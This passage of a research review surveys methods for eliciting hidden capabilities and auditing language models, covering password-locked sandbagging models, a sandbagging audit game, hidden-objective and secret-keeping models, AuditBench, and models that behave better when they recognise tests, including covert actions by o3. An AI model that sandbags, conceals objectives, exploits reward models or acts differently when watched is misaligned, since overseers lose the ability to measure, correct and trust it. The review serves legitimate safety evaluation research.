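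Later work has mostly supported Deeb and Roger's diagnosis. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to do too much damage. Some newer defences reduce how much knowledge fine-tuning restores. Splitting the facts as Deeb and Roger did would help show whether those defences remove knowledge or only slow its return.

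### Models that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* provides the missing control for dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the relevant text and some without it. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. A milder version passed those from the last stage of training to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

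The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models defended by circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting. After fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores. The same text did not change the filtered models' scores, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge already. Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a useful check even where no filtered model exists, because a model can learn so little about the tested subject from it.

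The project also showed that a score can rise without any knowledge being recovered or taught. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. An attack on the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed in the added format. Fine-tuning on deliberately false biology also often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't teach true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the scores in the 30s and 40s that other studies report for unlearned models may likewise involve little knowledge of biology.

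Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the creators of the WMDP questions and documents reported spending over $200,000. The filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

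Filtering pre-training data provides a control for knowledge but apparently not for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, the resulting models sometimes resisted prompting attacks less well after safety training than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues found that such filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning either. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any precise facts. If so, a tester cannot find out whether fine-tuning revealed a bad tendency or created it simply by training a comparison model on filtered data.

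### Measuring how much the training supplied

Another approach is to measure how much useful information the model takes from the training examples. Donoway and colleagues treat each correct answer as a message that costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to that answer. An answer with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one that the model was sure of costs nothing. Their measure, excess description length, is

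EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × ℓ_final

ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of training answers, and ℓ_final is the average loss on answers to new questions after training.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach 0.2 bits after 100 examples. The first had a hidden ability, and its loss fell to 0.2 bits right after the first answer, for a total of 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits. Subtracting the 20 bits that 100 answers would total at the final loss leaves 1.8 bits. The second had to learn the subject, and its loss fell steadily from 2 bits to 0.2, for a total of 110 bits. Subtracting the same 20 bits leaves 90, so the second model took in 50 times as much information to reach the same loss.

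The measure depends on the training method, so two models are comparable only if they receive the same training. A model's first few examples may also teach it how to format an answer, which can look like learning the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer itself. Their illustrations are deliberately simple mathematical models, but experiments give similar results. *Bits That Count* reports that when the ability is already there, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

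Testers can also limit how much information the training can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which is too little to hold a course in mathematics.

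Comparing models of different sizes can also help show whether fine-tuning taught an ability or brought out an existing one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions substantially improved the reasoning of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. If the 29 solutions had been enough to teach the skill, they should have helped the smaller models too. This result isn't conclusive, because larger models may learn more from each example, but together with the small number of examples it makes teaching an unlikely explanation.

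### Models built to underperform

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to do so, or a future model might do it to avoid restrictions. In both cases, testers couldn't know how much ability the score missed. Researchers therefore build models in which they know how much ability is hidden.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Testers can use the password to confirm that the ability is present and to measure it. They then try to bring it out without the password and compare the two scores to see how much of it they have recovered.

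On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when each area had its own password.

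The recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from a weaker model raised the locked models above that weaker model, but often left them far below their performance with the password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge answers, worked well for code. It did much worse for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject, because the locked model then produced almost no correct solutions to reward. Relying on good demonstrations is a problem for testing very capable models, because people may be unable to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

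A password lock added by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to break. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the amount was still small. A real sandbagging model might use a more complicated rule than checking for a password to decide when to underperform.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of eliciting hidden abilities from password-locked models and from models whose abilities were hidden with circuit breaking. Prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities but steering failed, and they recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) later found that steering matched fine-tuning on password-locked models when it changed the right components. Steering helps to tell a suppressed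 ability from a newly taught one because a fixed change to the activations is less likely to teach the model something new than training on correct answers is.

### An audit by the UK AI Security Institute

In these experiments the testers knew that the models were hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared two password-locked sandbaggers and three honest models. Some of the models, including honest ones, also had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, the second team had a small Llama model that it knew was honest.

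The testers estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations per test from a stronger model. The table gives their overall probabilities.

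| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the testers got only Oak right. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only one fit to deploy. With training, they got Cedar and Maple right but Oak wrong. Flipping a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct verdicts on average. With only five models, getting one right doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, since coin flips would do that badly or worse about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the testers may also have exaggerated their probabilities to meet the thresholds.

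Reading transcripts mostly misled the testers. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but plenty in Yew's, even though Yew was essentially a copy of the small honest model they used for comparison. They also looked for models that improved unusually much under new prompts, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes when the prompts had nothing to do with the task.

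The deception probes did better. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, and the testers would have made somewhat better predictions by trusting the probes. The testers had reasons not to, since the double negatives set off false alarms and the probe for Oak did not work properly. A white-box method had found something that the black-box methods missed, but the testers had no good way of knowing it.

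Training on one correct demonstration from the test itself was the most effective method, restoring full performance in both sandbaggers on every test where they had been underperforming. The result for Oak came only from a later analysis, because the testers had run out of time before training it on the relevant test, a set of hacking challenges. They had not trained Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the testers would probably have identified Oak as a sandbagger and concluded that Yew was not one.

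But some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so it remained under suspicion, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The training had clearly taught the models something new, but a tester who knew only the scores might have mistaken the improvement for a suppressed ability.

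Training can raise a sandbagging model's score by more than the suppressed ability accounts for. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, whereas training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 of those points had nothing to do with the password lock. The testers also trained for many rounds and kept the round with the best test score, which would exaggerate the gains of any model, whether or not it was sandbagging.

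Other kinds of training were less reliable. Training Cedar on a demonstration from the science test raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests did not raise its hacking score, because Oak sandbagged only on the hacking challenges. The honest comparison model also improved on tests it had not been trained on, so this kind of improvement was not a sign of sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not improve either sandbagger's scores, although earlier studies had found that it could help.

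After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights, which they thought might disrupt whatever made a model underperform. The best noisy version of a sandbagger scored on average about 9% higher than the original on tests where the model was underperforming, and 4% higher on tests where it was performing well. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. They also broke the activations down into features that people can interpret. Some of these looked suspicious in the sandbaggers, but a feature for refusing unethical requests was also highly active in the ordinary Llama model during harmless tests.

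The testers had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models. They caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three honest models. So their failure in the main game depended partly on how hard the other team had tried to mislead them. Ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model.

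### Recovery without proof of concealment

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal only requires that no model ends up performing below its ability, so it does no harm if an honest model improves too. Testers who want to detect sandbagging also have to explain why the honest model improved. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train models on demonstrations from the test before measuring dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

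That is often enough for deciding whether to release a model's weights, because if one demonstration brings out a skill, it hardly matters whether the model had been hiding it. However, the advice may not hold for a model that sandbags strategically. Such a model could perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and keep underperforming elsewhere, and experiments on password-locked models don't test for that.

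A gain from fine-tuning isn't enough to accuse a developer or a model of concealment, since Baobab gained 10 points and was hiding nothing. A tester would also need to know how much honest models of similar ability gain from the same training, and would preferably have a method that affects only sandbagging models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) works towards such a method by looking for components that reveal hidden abilities when changed but have little effect on accuracy when a model is answering honestly. Until such methods work on models whose hidden abilities testers don't already know about, fine-tuning can show that a model is able to do more than it did when prompted, but not that anyone was hiding the ability.

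## Prompts against internals in finding hidden knowledge and aims

To test which tools reveal what a model is hiding, researchers train a secret or a bad habit into a model, give auditors different tools, and count how often they discover it. In several of these experiments, the best prompting tool beats the best white-box tool, so the gap is negative.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

One well-known experiment seems to favour white-box access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts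 through an interface, did not.

However, the three successful teams also had the model's training data, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access. The data probably helped a lot, because it included invented documents about reward models and their biases, which a team could find by searching for odd material. The result shows that weights and training data together helped, but not how much the weights contributed. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the interface team.

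Later work on the same model does more to separate the two kinds of access. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave automated investigators a tool made of two language models. One of them, V, describes an activation h in words, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average of

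‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Investigators with this tool found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than investigators with other tools. Unlike in earlier work, they could do so without the training data, which makes this better evidence for the value of internals than the results of the four teams.

The descriptions need checking because this training doesn't reward them for being true. For example, the description produced for a text about a royal dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than single details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded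 true statements and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compares methods that use prompts with methods that use a model's internals, all without access to the training data. The researchers trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second receives an encoded instruction along with the user's question, follows it and refuses to reveal it. The third answers as if the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. All three used their secrets about as well as ordinary models given the same information in the prompt, so they did have hidden knowledge to elicit.

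One of the white-box tools was the logit lens. The last step in a language model's computation turns its final activations into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step early, to an activation h from a middle layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W is the model's table for converting activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "gold" ranks high in the middle layers while the model writes a refusal, the auditor has a good lead.

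Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into a few features from a long list that it has learned:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the activations, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present (usually zero), and b is a constant. To label a feature, people or language models look at the texts that activate it most. Many features reveal little because they are active almost everywhere, so the researchers ranked features by average strength multiplied by log(1/q), where q is how often the feature is active in general. With natural logarithms, the multiplier is 0.7 for a feature active half the time and 6.9 for one active once in a thousand tokens.

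The auditor, a small language model, had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. When the secret-keeping models answered ordinary questions, showing the auditor these tools' readings improved its guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before any secret training. These did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other cases, the useful information must have come from the secret training, not from the questions or the tool.

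When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods were prefilling the model's answer and having the model write the user's next message from supplied opening words. They succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools helped less, apparently because a model can refuse a direct question with little trace of the secret in its activations. Almost no method worked well on the secret word, though prefilling did better when the auditor also asked for the word in another language.

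### Asking a model about activations

Token lists and feature labels take some interpreting. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain questions about activations instead. The tester takes an activation v from the model under investigation and adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

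The scaling makes the added part as long as the original, so activations of different sizes can be used without adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, such as yes-or-no questions about a text and predictions of the words before or after it. None of the training activations came from a secret-keeping model.

On the models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, the oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. They found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. The models and their secrets were the same as before, so the gap changed only because the tool was better.

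A common objection to such tools is that they may only reconstruct the text the model was reading and use nothing else in the activations. Models with a secret word offer a partial check, since they never write the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve such models with autoencoders trained on the original models, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The hints in the text might still have revealed some of the words.

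Bazzani and Mossing took a different approach to the objection. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so it had picked up more than it could report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor who only wants the fact could therefore use a stronger model and ignore the internals, but would still need them to learn what the small model has picked up.

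### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The broadest comparison so far is Anthropic's AuditBench. Its 14 behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained each behaviour into copies of Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or one that also penalised confessions directly, for a total of 56 models.

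The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The investigator audited every model 16 times in each of 13 configurations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
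|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

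In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. The three best tools used an additional language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without that model, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, so the prompting method mattered less than the number and variety of prompts.

How well white-box tools worked depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, they hardly changed the rate. On models given the stronger training against confession, white-box tools scored 3.5 to 3.8 points below ordinary chat. When the researchers combined the stronger training with conversations, no white-box or prompting tool beat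 ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Results varied even more between individual behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two prompting tools. None of the white-box tools helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. But when the models wrote the user's side of the conversation, they tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with milder training.

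### Why evidence may not help

A tool that can turn up good evidence may still not help the investigator, and the simplest reason is that the investigator doesn't use it. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without generated prompts, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

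Some tools also produce false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following these up. With Petri's reports, the investigator identified models that wrongly deferred to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified models with strong views on animal welfare in 37 audits, down from 60, because it relied on the reports and explored less by itself.

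The investigator must also think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knew the answer would have recognised the hint. A more capable investigator might have recognised it too, and the gap would then have changed even though the model and the tool stayed the same.

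Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separate what a tool's output contains from what an investigator makes of it. Let D be the answers that an auditor has already seen, V the model's explanation of them, W the output of a white-box tool and Y the model's answer to a new question X. If A is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the information given, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

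where I measures how much W adds about the answer once everything else is known. If it adds 0.02 nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.69), accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The difference can't fall below zero, because a perfect auditor would ignore a useless tool. When honesty steering reduced the success rate in AuditBench, then, the fault lay in how the investigator used its results.

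The inequality also describes what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If better prompting would have revealed the same thing, a white-box tool's success doesn't show that it found anything prompting couldn't. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car with certain properties. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false rule, and some weren't trained to explain them. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table gives its accuracy.

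| What the auditor used | Truthful explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and a prefilled explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and a rule-fitting program | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each property contributed to a decision, was the best white-box method. It beat the prefilled explanation except when the models' explanations were truthful. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. They mostly picked up which properties the model had read about, because a property such as a car's colour leaves a trace in the activations whether or not it affects the decision.

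The rule-fitting program had no access to internals, but it used the fact that every rule was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, well inside the margin of error of about 2 points. The program had an unfair advantage, because real auditors rarely know what form a hidden rule takes. Even so, its results suggest that a small positive gap may come from weak analysis of the black-box evidence.

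### The same models with three different gaps

A tool from Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), described in *Introspection Adapters*, changed the AuditBench results again. They trained hundreds of behaviours into copies of one model, then trained a single set of weight changes that made each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add the same changes to a new model made from the same original. The method is white-box because it changes the model's weights, although the auditor then only asks the altered model questions.

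The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues reported a 44% success rate for the best earlier white-box tool. Combining their figures with AuditBench's gives three different gaps for the same 56 models.

| Tools available | Best white-box | Best black-box | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier white-box tools, prompting without generated prompts | 44% | 35.5% | +8.5 |
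| Earlier white-box tools, prompting with generated prompts | 44% | 58.0% | −14 |
| Introspection adapter, prompting with generated prompts | 59% | 58.0% | +1 |

The last figure is uncertain, because Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the strongest rival tool, which would make the gap 6 points. With either figure, the gap went from positive to negative and back while the models stayed the same, so these changes don't reflect changes in how deep the training went. A gap in finding hidden aims is a comparison of tools on particular models, and any report of it should give the date and name the tools.

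A negative gap does not count against access to internals, since anyone with that access can also write prompts. AuditBench mostly added one tool at a time, so its results show which tool helps most by itself, but not how much a white-box tool adds to the best prompting.

The adapter also has weaknesses. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a public copy of the model from the four-team experiment, which had learned 52 habits that please reward models. The model admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them. On the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's audit, the adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. Such a claim would therefore be a reason to investigate further but would not prove sandbagging.

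### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers planted almost all of these secrets by narrow fine-tuning, and flaws that arise in ordinary training may be different. *AuditBench* acknowledges this, citing evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that develops gradually may be spread more widely. If so, the experiments overstate how well white-box tools work, and even so those tools often did worse than black-box ones. In an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, fine-tuning left such an obvious trace in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word, until the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

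Planted flaws can also make prompting look more effective than it is. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in over 80% of audits on AuditBench models trained on documents, but its advantage was much smaller on those trained on conversations. A model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about its own bad behaviour will tend to produce similar documents when asked to continue a text. Few natural flaws are likely to come with such documents, so the 58.0% average probably overstates how well the method would work on an ordinary model.

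Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese open models whose developers had trained them to avoid or falsify answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than planting secrets in models themselves. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers might include. Text completion and prompts with a series of truthful example answers both worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found no evidence that sparse autoencoders were effective.

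Fine-tuning did best on one of the two models tested. Over ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking originally revealed 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%, far more than with any other method. This is a large gap in favor of white-box elicitation, on a model that was not built for the experiment. Part of the gap may arise because this model always writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes prefilling, a black-box method, less effective. On the larger Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning had no such lead.

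Detecting the false answers was easier than replacing them with true ones. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge the accuracy of its own answers, presented as another model's, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Probes did worse than this prompt on Qwen3-32B and about as well on the smaller model.

For natural tendencies, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a partial answer to the problem that fine-tuning can create a habit as well as reveal one. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small random share p of the adjustable weights to change. They then calculate

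R = (behaviour after training a share p) / (behaviour after training all of them)

A model that already has a behaviour should need fewer adjustable weights to show it. With 5% of the weights adjustable, R was 0.64 when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to claim falsely that it had run code, and zero when it learned to lash out at users or to recommend hard drugs. These results matched a large search of prompts by Chowdhury and colleagues, which had found the false claims but neither of the other behaviours. With all the weights adjustable, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared.

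However, the auditor has to suspect the behaviour before they can write the training examples, and in this case prompting had already found it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

White-box tools can also help explain a flaw that is already visible in a model's replies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it strongly represented the user's first language as Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Here too, the internals were most useful to people who also had the training data.

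Prompting can also miss hidden aims. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits failed to detect a model's hidden loyalty to one politician unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured.

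## Models that behave better when they think they are being tested

Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a hidden loyalty because they did not know whom to ask about. A black-box audit can also fail because the model recognises it as an audit. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early case in which Claude 3 Opus began to reason about being in a test while searching a text for information.

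In October 2025 Anthropic held back some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that the scenarios were tests. The scenarios had given it opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage of the system card that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real extreme situations.

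Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises the test and at rate u when it doesn't. A black-box test then measures

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u

If q is 50%, a is 2% and u is 20%, the test gives a misbehavior rate of 11%. In real use, the rate would be 20% if the model never suspects a test. A model that misbehaves 11% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score, so a tester can't distinguish the two models by score alone.

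Sorting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test doesn't solve this, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also have the crudest temptations, and the model might have behaved well in them anyway. A better experiment is to keep the scenarios the same, suppress the model's recognition of the test and check whether it behaves worse.

### Editing the reasoning

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that edited the reasoning OpenAI's model o3 writes out before it replies or acts. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, meaning actions it concealed from the people it was working for. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered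 it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

The inserted text lowered o3's rate of bad behavior. It should have raised the rate if any interference with the reasoning made o3 behave worse, so the content of the reasoning probably mattered. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because the experiments start from different rates. This is presumably because researchers can only remove thoughts about being tested from runs that contain them.

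The 11-point rise may understate how much o3's conduct depended on recognising tests, because deleting a written thought may leave the recognition in the activations. Even with those thoughts deleted, though, o3 acted covertly in only 24.2% of cases, so most of its good conduct in these tests remained.

Apollo Research points out that ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this experiment. The tester has to see the model's raw reasoning, rewrite it and let the model continue, which companies don't usually let customers do. The method is still black-box elicitation, because editing the reasoning is a kind of prefilling and changes only text, not activations or weights. It requires more access than a chat window provides, but less than access to the weights.

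That intermediate level has become harder to get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that outside users generally can't prefill part of an answer on Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model. In some of its own audits, Anthropic also prefills the model's reasoning, which commercial users can't do at all.

### Steering against test recognition

Steering can act on a model's recognition that it is being tested, even when the model never writes this down. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included experiments of this kind, and the company repeated them on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

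For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded the model's activations on pairs of texts. In one pair, the first text described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with a user, and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a pattern v that should represent being in a test. During the experiment, the researchers weakened this pattern in the activations h:

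h′ = h − 0.1 × v

They scaled the patterns so that a strength of 1 matched the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer. Above a strength of roughly 0.1, the output started to degenerate. As a control, they also steered with patterns from pairs unrelated to tests, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

The main measure came from automated audits, in which one model puts another through a wide range of simulated situations. Anthropic tried four patterns related to testing. Suppressing the one described above made Opus 4.6 misbehave moderately more and write less often about being in a test. The other three patterns and the random controls had much smaller effects on both. With that first pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

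Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and from obeying harmful system prompts. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero under all forms of steering. Flattery and cooperation with instructions to mislead a user also stayed near zero.

The results for an early version of Mythos Preview were similar. Anthropic suppressed patterns for being in a test, being under monitoring and behaving differently when observed. This moderately increased misconduct, again mostly help with misuse, though the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

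The gap in these experiments is the rate of misconduct when the model's recognition of the test is suppressed, minus the rate in the same tests without interference. It measures how much a model's good conduct depends on believing that someone is watching, which is a different kind of depth from what fine-tuning attacks measure. A model might refuse dangerous requests just as reliably in private as under observation, and so show no gap, yet answer them after fine-tuning on ten examples. A model that had never learned any dangerous biology could still behave honestly only during tests.

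Anthropic also looked for hidden abilities in Opus 4.6 by repeating the steering on two sets of questions about practical biology. Neither suppressing test recognition nor suppressing refusal changed the model's accuracy significantly, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging on those questions.

### Spoken and unspoken awareness

A model's awareness of being tested is spoken if it mentions a test in its reply or written reasoning, and unspoken if only its activations indicate that awareness. Anthropic estimated both for Mythos Preview. It first discarded audits that themselves mentioned testing or monitoring. It then described the activations at the start of each of the model's turns, using the part of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder that turns activations into text.

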